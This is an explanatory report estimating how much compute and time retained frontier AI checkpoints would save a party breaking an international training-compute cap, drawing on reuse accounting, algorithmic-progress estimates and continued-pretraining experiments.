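# Retained frontier AI checkpoints as a head start on training after a compute cap

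## What a checkpoint holds and why it matters under a compute cap

A frontier AI model is a large neural network trained near the limit of what the best-equipped developers can afford. It is stored as a file of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one of the network's simple processing units acts on another. The largest models have a trillion or more weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is noise. Training changes the weights in small steps until the output becomes useful. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, if only so that they can resume the run after a chip fails.

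An international agreement to cap or halt frontier training would stop new runs, but developers would still hold the checkpoints they had made before the cap (retained checkpoints), and anyone who had downloaded published weights would still have those. The *Summary* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, cites an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as of 2025. How much compute, time and engineering would a party save if it broke the agreement and started from one of these checkpoints instead of from random weights?

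### How developers make a frontier model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The network reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After every batch of text, the training algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but tends to continue a user's text when the user wants an answer.

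Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it further on worked examples, on human preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from rewards for answers that a program can check automatically. The same report says that post-training needs only moderate compute but a lot of labour. It also says that since early 2025, more of the gains in capability have come from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, than from size alone.

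The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, the chip many policy papers use as a reference, performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit format common in training. A run's FLOP total measures the amount of computation, while its duration also depends on how many chips share the work and how busy they are kept.

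*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training timeline for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 had a cluster of 1,024 H100s for the work. The base model took about 47 days, nearly all of it spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining, and post-training took about nine more days. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for building a leading system from scratch.

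Someone who held the Olmo 3 base checkpoint and wanted to reproduce the finished model could start on day 48, skipping the first 47 days. That is the largest possible saving, and it applies only to recreating the same model. A party breaking a treaty presumably wants a better model than the ones it already has, and it is much less clear how many of the 47 days the checkpoint would save in training one.

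### Caps and breakout

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term in this sense for a hypothetical agreement between NATO's members and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs and 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. A cap can also limit how many chips anyone may run together.

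People could still find better training methods under a compute cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half of them could have been developed even under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100s. A party that cheats five years into an agreement would therefore probably combine old weights with newer methods. Better methods make the weights more valuable by getting more out of them, but also less valuable by reducing the compute needed to train from scratch.

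In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" to mean an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Here it means, more broadly, any party's attempt to train a more capable model than the agreement allows. Breakout time runs from the start of the attempt until the forbidden model exists, and other governments have to notice and act within that time. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving AI chips in existence may make it too short. They think a country without the chips and the factories that make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. Retained checkpoints also shorten breakout time, but no treaty specifies by how much.

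Even a head start of a few months could matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. In its worked example, the pause stays worthwhile for both only while the leading country has at least about 6.9 months to answer a secret advance by the country behind. Growing compute lets the country behind catch up sooner, and this window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Gan assumes the inputs rather than estimating them, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if the real window is anywhere near that short, a head start of one or two months would shorten it substantially.

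### Using an old model and training it further

People worry about existing models for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that somebody can run a model and ask it, for example, how to find a flaw in a piece of software. This takes no training, so a cap on training doesn't prevent it. The second, which is the subject here, is that somebody can train the model further to make a stronger one.

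Using an old model is harder to distinguish from training on it when the old model does research. AI 2040: Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China slow down AI development together. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest that quotes it at length, the plan advises against publishing frontier weights partly because covert projects could use them to set off an intelligence explosion, a fast loop of AI systems improving AI systems. Part of the danger is that the old model could work as a research assistant, which would speed up a breakout whether or not the new model inherited anything from it. Such help counts as use, but training the new model on text the old model wrote counts as training, because what the old model learned ends up in the new weights.

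### What may survive, and what each part allows

The final weights are the most likely thing to survive. A party that has them can run the model, post-train it further, or use it to generate training data. It can also resume pretraining, but the final weights are an awkward starting point because post-training has already trained the model towards a particular way of answering. Outsiders sometimes have access only to the final weights. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of their own model.

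A base model is a cleaner starting point than a post-trained one because engineers can train it further on general text, or apply post-training methods invented after the cap, without first undoing earlier post-training.

Intermediate checkpoints are saved partway through a training run. They are useful because towards the end of pretraining, engineers lower the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and switch to a more selective mix of data. Resuming from a finished base model usually means raising the learning rate again, which disturbs some of what the model has learned. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate was lowered avoids this and lets a developer redo only the last part of the run. Ai2, for example, ran two versions of the stage after general pretraining in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each, and merged the results, all within about a day and a half.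 *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for a single Ai2 model and reports that Ai2 saves one at least every 1,000 training steps.

The optimizer state is less familiar. Most developers of language models train with the Adam algorithm or a close relative, and plain Adam stores two running averages for every weight. At each step the algorithm works out a gradient g, which says how the prediction error would change if the weight w moved a little, and then updates

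m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose influence. The equations omit a small correction for the first steps. The average m smooths out noise in the update direction, and v scales each weight's step according to the usual size of its gradients. To resume a run exactly where it stopped, engineers need the weights, m, v, and the run's position in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

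All this takes up more room than the model itself. For a model with a trillion weights, in a common arrangement:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| First running average, m, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Second running average, v, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Everything | 14 | 14 TB |

Developers keep the master copy because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight. Rounding the master copy reproduces the working weights, so a checkpoint could leave them out and take 12 TB. Some developers store the averages at lower precision and need less. The working weights alone are enough to run the model or start training it further, and at 2 TB they fit on one consumer drive. Keeping 267 full checkpoints, including the working weights, would take about 3,700 TB, so a developer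 has an ordinary reason to delete most of them.

Losing the optimizer state sets training back very little, because the 2 TB of weights hold nearly everything that took a lot of compute to learn. Each of the optimizer's two running averages reaches back over roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, which is ten and twenty steps at the common settings of 0.9 and 0.95. Training restarted from the weights alone therefore rebuilds both averages almost at once, although engineers would normally take small steps until it has.

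A party may also hold the training data and code. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published the training text, the larger pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens it came from, the training and evaluation software, and the logs. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the pool takes up about 36 TB, more than the full checkpoint of the hypothetical trillion-weight model. The data and code help even a party that starts again from random weights, since it can skip collecting and cleaning text and can copy settings known to work. They also help with further training, where engineers often mix in some of the old text so that the model does not forget it. A company that breaks an agreement using its own model may have everything, while a state that downloaded another developer's model has the final weights and whatever else the developer published.

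### Routes from an old model to a new one

Developers can use a retained checkpoint to build a stronger model in five main ways. In continued pretraining, they train the existing network on more text, either general or from a field where it is weak. In model growth, they build a larger network out of the smaller trained one, for instance by copying layers, and train it further. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher), so the two need not share an architecture. Synthetic data is a less direct route, in which the old model writes, rewrites or filters text and the new model trains on it as on any other text. More post-training keeps the same network and trains it on further examples or with more reinforcement learning. Ai2 did this with its own model soon after release, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the longer reinforcement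 learning improved it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model, and concludes that it can spread advanced capabilities but cannot directly push the frontier forward. This is a serious limit for a breakout, unless the student model only needs the teacher for a quick start and is meant to overtake it later.

### The two claims

The argument for worrying about retained checkpoints is that pretraining takes the most compute, so a party that keeps a pretrained model has already done most of the work a breakout would require. Some model builders reason similarly for commercial and national purposes. *Thomson* (2026), a report on building models for national self-reliance, defends starting from published weights because more large-scale pretraining no longer brings large improvements, which greatly reduces dependence on "the most costly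 stage of training". Later generations of its models can then build on its own earlier checkpoints, though the report acknowledges that the architecture is harder to change at this stage. Openness about research would, if anything, make the weights matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind Plan A, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under that policy, a cheating party would already have the methods and would mainly lack chips and weights.

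The opposing claim is that a retained checkpoint saves little compute, because the forbidden model must be much larger. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) argued similarly that when training budgets multiply every year, everything spent on earlier models adds little to the next run. More post-training might avoid the need for a larger model, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best scores models reach after post-training rise fairly steadily with training compute. This finding describes what developers have achieved so far, so it cannot rule out a better method. It does give some reason to doubt that post-training can give a small, old model any capability a developer wants.

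A state with uranium enriched to 20 percent has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, and according to the first claim, a retained checkpoint is a similar stockpile. But weapons-grade uranium is a fixed target, while a forbidden model can be any size. The comparison may be about right if a breakout needs only modestly more compute than the old model, and is badly misleading if it needs a hundred times as much.

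Saved compute is the natural measure for comparing the claims. It is the FLOP that a run from random weights would need to reach a given performance, minus the FLOP needed to reach it from the checkpoint. Suppose the run from random weights would take 10²⁶ FLOP and the run from the checkpoint 7 × 10²⁵. The checkpoint saves 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 percent, however much compute went into making it. On a fixed set of chips, equally well used, training time also falls by 30 percent, but the checkpoint doesn't shorten the months spent assembling the chips and getting them to work together.

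## Compute accounting: what share of a breakout run a checkpoint replaces

The compute a checkpoint saves depends on the size of the old training run relative to the breakout run, and on how much of the old training carries over. Matthew Barnett worked through the arithmetic in Epoch AI's 2023 report on recycling foundation models. (He is not the Peter Barnett who catalogued improvements to pretraining.) He concluded that old models help little, but he assumed that training budgets keep multiplying. The same arithmetic gives a different result once a cap has stopped that growth.

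### Why recycling gains little while budgets grow

Matthew Barnett compares real compute with adjusted compute. Real compute, C, is the FLOP a developer uses on a run that builds on an older model. Adjusted compute, A, is the FLOP that a run from random weights would have needed for the same performance. Reusing the older model saves compute when A/C is above 1, and the saving is A − C. At a ratio of 1.25, a developer who uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model that would otherwise have taken 10²⁶.

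He considers two methods. In the first, kickstarting, the old model teaches the new one during the early part of its training, which makes it a form of distillation. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, each with r times the compute of the last and each taught by its predecessor. Then

Aₙ = Cₙ + αAₙ₋₁

The reuse efficiency α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the older model's adjusted compute the new model inherits. Barnett had little evidence about its size. He cites a 2018 paper on reinforcement learning in which a model with a teacher reached a baseline in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps, which would correspond to an α of about 0.9.

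Dividing both sides by Cₙ gives

Aₙ/Cₙ = 1 + (α/r) × Aₙ₋₁/Cₙ₋₁

and after many rounds the ratio settles at r/(r − α). Take r = 5 and assume perfect reuse, so that α = 1. The latest run contributes all of its own compute, the run before it adds a fifth as much, the one before that a twenty-fifth, and so on:

A/C = 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1.25

A developer who lost no compute in reusing checkpoints would still need new compute for 80 percent of each model's training, which makes the ratio of total to new compute 1.25. Halving the reuse efficiency, α, lowers this ratio only to 1.11, so the uncertainty about α makes little difference when budgets grow this fast. Repeating the reuse for years also adds little, because the first round already brings the ratio to 1.2.

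Barnett calculated the ceiling on A/C for four growth rates, using Epoch AI's trend estimates from 2022 and assuming perfect reuse:

| What grows | Growth per year | Highest possible A/C |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 1.3 |
| Training compute and software efficiency | 10.5× | 1.1 |
| Hardware efficiency only, at constant spending | 1.3× | 4.1 |
| Hardware and software efficiency, at constant spending | 3.3× | 1.4 |

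Software efficiency here means better training methods, which let a developer get more from each FLOP. The first two rows describe the race as it stood in 2023, which is why he expected only a modest gain. The third row is closest to a world where governments have frozen both the size of training runs and research into better methods. Its ceiling is about three times as high.

In the second method, model augmentation, the developer keeps the old weights, changes the architecture or the training algorithm, and trains further. This covers both continued pretraining and model growth. Barnett thought it less promising, because old weights bring an old architecture with them and may not benefit fully from newer methods. He writes

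Aₙ = βPₙCₙ + Aₙ₋₁

where Pₙ is the efficiency of the best current methods relative to those of the first year, and β is the fraction of that efficiency the old network can use. A run from random weights would achieve PₙCₙ. So the developer inherits Aₙ₋₁ but gives up (1 − β)PₙCₙ, and over a long series of models the trade is worthwhile only if β exceeds 1 − 1/q, where q is the yearly growth of compute and software efficiency together. With q at 10.5, the break-even value is about 0.905. An old network that missed a tenth of the benefit of new methods would already be a worse starting point than random weights. Barnett's simulations point the same way, and he expected developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most.

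He acknowledges that reuse efficiency may change with model size and that other ways of recycling may exist, neither of which his model includes. He also treats progress in methods as an outside input, although old models could speed it up by helping with research. That could well help a breakout more than the inherited training does.

### What a cap changes

Nearly all of Barnett's pessimism comes from the growth rate. After a cap, the lawful frontier stops advancing, and a party planning a breakout chooses its own target, which could be a model only modestly beyond the ones it already has.

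Most cheaters would still not reach the ceiling of 4.1, because it assumes an endless series of models, each built on the last. With perfect reuse and compute growing by a factor of 1.3 a year, the ratio is about 1.8 after one round and 3.4 after five. A breakout is more likely to be a single run, which makes the accounting simpler.

Let C₀ be the compute the checkpoint holds, T the compute the target model would need from random weights, and e the fraction of C₀ that carries over. The run from the checkpoint then needs T − eC₀, and the saved share is

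saved share = eC₀/T

| Target, T | Saved share if e = 1 | Saved share if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × C₀ | 100% | 50% |
| 2 × C₀ | 50% | 25% |
| 5 × C₀ | 20% | 10% |
| 10 × C₀ | 10% | 5% |

The value of e has to be measured by experiment, and the two columns use round numbers to bracket the possibilities. The top row at full carry-over is trivial, because a party that wants a model equal to its checkpoint already has one. The 5 × C₀ row reproduces Barnett's result, since saving a fifth of the compute is equivalent to an A/C of 1.25. That row also represents about one year of growth before a cap, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year. The report also notes that if this trend continues until 2030, runs could be roughly 3,000 times as large as today's. A present-day checkpoint would save about 0.03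 percent of the compute for a run of that size.

The history of scaling suggests that negotiators should worry about the lower rows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to analyse 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The best model at the end of that period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start, and by their decomposition the extra compute alone could account for the whole improvement. If large gains in capability take large multiples of compute, an old checkpoint will replace almost none of the compute needed for a breakout run that aims at such a gain.

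But their data stop in March 2025, and developers have since got more of their gains from post-training. A party might hold a 10²⁶ FLOP model and think that another 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would give it what it wants. Someone without the checkpoint would have to do both stages, so T is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the checkpoint saves 91 percent of it. The share a checkpoint saves therefore depends on how much more training it would take to get from today's models to the ones a treaty is meant to prevent, which nobody knows.

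Training FLOP is also a poor guide to how useful a checkpoint is, because some runs are much more wasteful than others. Mertens and colleagues find that even among models from the same developers, after allowing for release date and compute, those at the 90th percentile turn compute into exam performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Two checkpoints trained with 10²⁶ FLOP each could therefore offer very different head starts. Strictly, C₀ should be the compute that a competent run from random weights would need to match the checkpoint. For a badly trained model, this could be far below the figure in the developer's records.

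### From FLOP to days

Converting shares into time requires a rate of computation. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes every chip runs at its full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about half its speed in an 8-bit format that some developers now use.

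Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a party has 10,000 such chips, a checkpoint of 10²⁶ FLOP and a target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training from random weights takes 584 days. Starting from the checkpoint takes 467 days with full carry-over and 526 with half carry-over. If the party only post-trains the checkpoint with another 10²⁵ FLOP, it needs about 12 days. A cluster running at 40 percent of its theoretical 16-bit speed would take two and a half times as long in every case, and the checkpoint with full carry-over would save 292 days instead of 117.

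The number of days saved is eC₀ divided by the speed of the cluster, regardless of the target. A fully reusable 10²⁶ checkpoint saves these 10,000 chips 117 days whether the party wants a model twice as large or fifty times as large. With 100,000 chips, the checkpoint saves 12 days out of 58. With 1,000 chips, it saves more than three years, but the run would still take nearly 13 years, and few governments would start a secret project on that schedule. For small clusters, only the post-training route is practical. A thousand chips could do the 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training in about four months, while the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone run outside monitored facilities would take 20 years.

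The days saved also shrink if chips keep accumulating during the agreement. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months even while both countries comply. A party whose hidden cluster grew at that pace would have 16 times the computing power after two years. Its run to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 37 days from random weights and 29 from the checkpoint, so the checkpoint would save only about a week, though that is still about a fifth of the run. If other governments need a fixed number of weeks to notice and act, the number of days saved matters more than the share of the run.

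### Depreciation

A checkpoint loses value as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g every year, then a run from random weights t years after a cap can match the checkpoint with C₀/gᵗ FLOP, where C₀ is the compute originally used to train it. If g is 3, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, a ninth of the original compute. On the 10,000 chips of the example, that takes 13 days instead of 117. A party that never had the checkpoint, or deleted it as the agreement required, would be 13 days behind a party that had kept it.

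The factor of three that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

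Newer estimates are mostly higher and even less certain. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b rises as methods improve. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and with an average k of 0.168 this means that compute requirements fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three generations disagree badly, however. The second alone implies 4 times a year and the third 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

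The same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured progress more directly. For each of several capability scores, it tracks the smallest training run to reach that score from March 2023 to September 2025 and fits a line. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by about 60 on a weighted average. The individual lines range from 2 to 30,000, which can't all be progress in methods. One of them starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, by the available estimates. Leaving out Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model still gives 16 for the median and 44 for the average. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

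In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho re-examined the published estimates of progress and found values from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. At the low end, Gundlach estimates progress of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Mertens and colleagues attribute a 7.5-fold gain to methods shared across the industry, which works out to roughly 3.5 times a year.

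The highest of these figures should be used cautiously when discounting the value of old checkpoints, because they partly measure the help that old models give. MIRI's analysis deliberately counts models that learned from the outputs of earlier ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* defends this on the ground that existing models will normally be available to whoever trains the next one. That is reasonable for predicting how fast capabilities spread, but it makes the figure wrong for comparing a party that has old models with one that has none, since the second party would not get the whole speed-up. Ho and colleagues dropped the models they knew to be distilled, so their factor of 6 suits this comparison better, although developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

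The table shows how much training from random weights it would take to match a 10²⁶ FLOP checkpoint at several rates of improvement, again assuming 10,000 chips at MIRI's rate.

| Improvement per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP, 117 days | 10²⁶ FLOP, 117 days |
| 1.3× | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 90 days | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 69 days |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 39 days | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 days |
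| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 days | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 days |
| 10× | 10²⁵ FLOP, 12 days | 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 day |

Algorithmic progress may not continue at past rates under a cap, even if governments leave research alone, because some improvements save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI's Ho describes experiments in which the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the progress that researchers measured between 2012 and 2023 may therefore have come from scaling up a few such inventions, and would have stopped had the scaling stopped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that under any long-lasting limit on compute, better algorithms accumulate but capabilities stagnate until someone has the compute to exploit them. A party that broke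 out and trained at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have that compute, and might benefit at once from several years of improvements that had looked minor in small lawful runs, provided it could tell in advance which of them would scale.

### Whether the old network can use new methods

Depreciation reduces the FLOP and days that a checkpoint saves, but not necessarily the share of the run, because a party training beyond its checkpoint also benefits from new methods in the remaining training. If those methods work as well on the old network as on a new one, the run takes T/gᵗ from random weights and (T − eC₀)/gᵗ from the checkpoint, so the saved share is still eC₀/T. In the running example, after two years of threefold annual progress, the breakout takes 65 days from random weights, 519 fewer than before the research progress. Starting from the checkpoint saves another 13 days, reducing the run to 52.

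If the methods work less well on the old network, Barnett's β comes back in. Assume that all of the old training carries over but that the old network gets only a fraction β of the benefit from current methods. The run from the checkpoint then costs (T − C₀)/(βgᵗ), which is cheaper than starting again only if

β > 1 − C₀/T

β has to exceed 0.5 for a target of twice the checkpoint, 0.8 for five times, and 0.9 for ten times. So the more ambitious the breakout, the more it matters that the old network can use progress made since the cap. If it could use none, and progress were threefold a year, a checkpoint would stop being worthwhile for a fivefold target after about two and a half months.

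That extreme is unlikely, because many improvements have nothing to do with the network's design. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not look very different as algorithms, yet progress at 10 times a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between them. He thinks much of the difference came from better training data. An old network can train on better text as readily as a new one, and it can take newer post-training too, so β may stay close to 1 for years. But β would fall sharply after a change of architecture. The transformer alone reduced compute 7.2-fold, according to the 2024 study, which is about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues fear changes like this because such jumps could arrive without warning. After another one, a party with old weights would probably do better to use them as a teacher or a source of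 text for a network of the new design.

### What a ban on research would do

A compute cap alone would not stop depreciation because, as Peter Barnett's catalogue suggests, much of the research could continue under it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments in a treaty would therefore have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model.

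Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research as well. Under their draft, inspectors of the larger permitted runs would check that developers use only methods on an approved list. MIRI says the list could include algorithms from before the agreement, and monitors would flag anything newer as a sign of forbidden research. If this worked perfectly, g would be 1 and research would never reduce the value of old checkpoints. Five years later, the 10²⁶ model would still take 117 days to replace, compared with half a day if methods improved threefold each year. If the ban were only partly effective and methods improved by a factor of 1.3 each year, replacing the model would take about a month.

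A research ban thus makes retained checkpoints more valuable, but it still makes a breakout much slower, even for a party that has one. Two years into the agreement, with research banned, a party with the checkpoint needs 467 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its 10,000 chips. With research allowed and methods improving threefold each year, it needs 52 days to train a model of the same quality, and a party without a checkpoint needs only 65. The ban does change what inspectors have to look for, because old weights remain one of the few shortcuts left, whereas without a ban they would soon become a minor part of the problem. A party that kept a checkpoint and did research in secret would have both the old weights and better methods, while everyone else's methods stood still.

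## Experiments on continuing or enlarging a trained model

How much a checkpoint saves depends on e, the fraction of the old training compute that carries over to the new run, which can only be determined by experiment. In the best-controlled tests of continued pretraining, between half and nearly all of the old compute carried over. In tests of enlarged networks, the fraction ranged from all to none. Most of these experiments used models trained with thousands of times less compute than the ones a treaty would cover, so estimates of e for those models also depend on whether the results hold at larger sizes.

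### Why resuming has a cost

By the end of pretraining, the learning rate has typically fallen to a tenth of its peak or less, so the model learns slowly from new text. If the developer raises the rate again, which researchers call re-warming, the model gets worse at first and then improves. As the model adapts to new text, it also loses some of what it learned from the old text, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

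Researchers track both effects with validation loss, the average error in predicting text kept out of training. A lower loss is better, and differences of a few hundredths can matter.

In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) started with a model with 410 million weights that had already seen 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. They trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer and cleaner collection from similar sources, raising the learning rate again to half, all or twice its original peak. All three versions ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained from random weights on SlimPajama alone. Higher peaks led to lower loss on SlimPajama but higher loss on the Pile. How gradually the rate rose made no lasting difference.

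A fourth version, trained at a constant learning rate, performed best on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens, but after 200 billion even the model started from random weights had overtaken it. So a party could keep the learning rate constant for a short run of additional training, but would need to re-warm it for a long one.

These comparisons show that the old weights helped, but not how much compute they saved, because the model trained from random weights never saw the old text. A fair test needs a model trained from random weights on both the old and the new text.

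### Replaying old text

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) compared continued training with training from scratch at two model sizes, 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters. The continued models were first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama. At the smaller size, the team also tested a much bigger change in data by continuing on about 200 billion tokens of German web text instead. The models trained from scratch used the old and new text together, for a total of 600 billion tokens with SlimPajama or about 500 billion with the German text.

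To limit forgetting, the team mixed some of the old text into every batch, a technique called replay. They removed an equal amount of new text, so replay cost no extra compute. For the smaller model, the final losses were:

| Share of old text in the mix | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
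| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained on everything | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the continued training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. Training on German text without replaying any old text raised it to 3.56, and 1 percent replay reversed about half of that increase. With 25 percent replay, the German model matched the retrained model's average of the two losses, 1.75, using 200 billion new tokens instead of 500 billion. With 5 percent replay, the SlimPajama model came within 0.02 of the retrained model for half the compute. The gap was also 0.02 for models with 9.6 billion weights.

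Replay requires some of the original training text, which a state that downloaded only the weights would not have. The state could probably use public web text instead, because replay needs little text and developers draw much of their pretraining text from the web.

The team also reset the optimizer state before every new stage, because people who download a model rarely get its optimizer state. The continued models still came this close, which fits the earlier estimate that the optimizer's running averages rebuild almost immediately.

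Re-warming still does some damage that replay has to repair. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose "infinite schedules", which hold the learning rate constant at a fairly high value indefinitely and lower it only to finish a model. A developer who saves a checkpoint just before that drop can later resume training at the same rate. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained a coding model from an unfinished checkpoint.

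### The disagreement over re-warming

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) give the opposite advice in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*. At NVIDIA, they took a model with 15 billion weights, already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained it on 300 billion more. Every schedule that began by raising the learning rate reduced accuracy on their benchmarks. They recommend starting at the final pretraining rate and lowering it to a hundredth of that value.

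Much of the conflict comes from differences in set-up. The NVIDIA team trained almost entirely on text from the original mix, and Gupta and colleagues had also found that re-warming does harm in that case. When they re-warmed their model on more of the Pile, its loss rose and did not recover within 50 billion tokens, because there was no new text to learn that could make up for the disturbance. The NVIDIA run was also short, at under 4 percent of the original training, whereas the Montreal experiments roughly doubled it. The NVIDIA team raised the learning rate to at most one and a half times the final rate, while Gupta and colleagues raised it to between five and twenty times.

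Later work mostly supports re-warming for larger changes. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) continued training a model with 100 million weights on computer code, and got a worse result with the low final learning rate than with a return to the original peak. They found the same when they doubled the size of the network. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* gives a formula for the loss that combines the separate effects of changing the text and lowering the learning rate. If that is right, no single rule about re-warming can suit every run. A party planning a breakout would presumably want a long run with a lot of new text, and would re-warm or start from an unfinished checkpoint.

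The NVIDIA experiment also shows how far a little extra training can go. Average accuracy on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics in several languages and programming, changed as follows:

| Further training | Share of the original training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48.9% |
| 100 billion tokens | 1.25% | 55.0% |
| 300 billion tokens | 3.75% | 56.1% |
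| 1 trillion tokens | 12.5% | 56.8% |

More than three quarters of the total gain came from the first 100 billion tokens. Longer training on the same text explains only part of the gain, since 300 billion more tokens of the original mix brought accuracy to 51.5 percent. The rest came from better schedules and better-chosen text, including 2.8 billion tokens of question-and-answer examples. Some of the improvement may be because such examples help a model retrieve what it has already learned.

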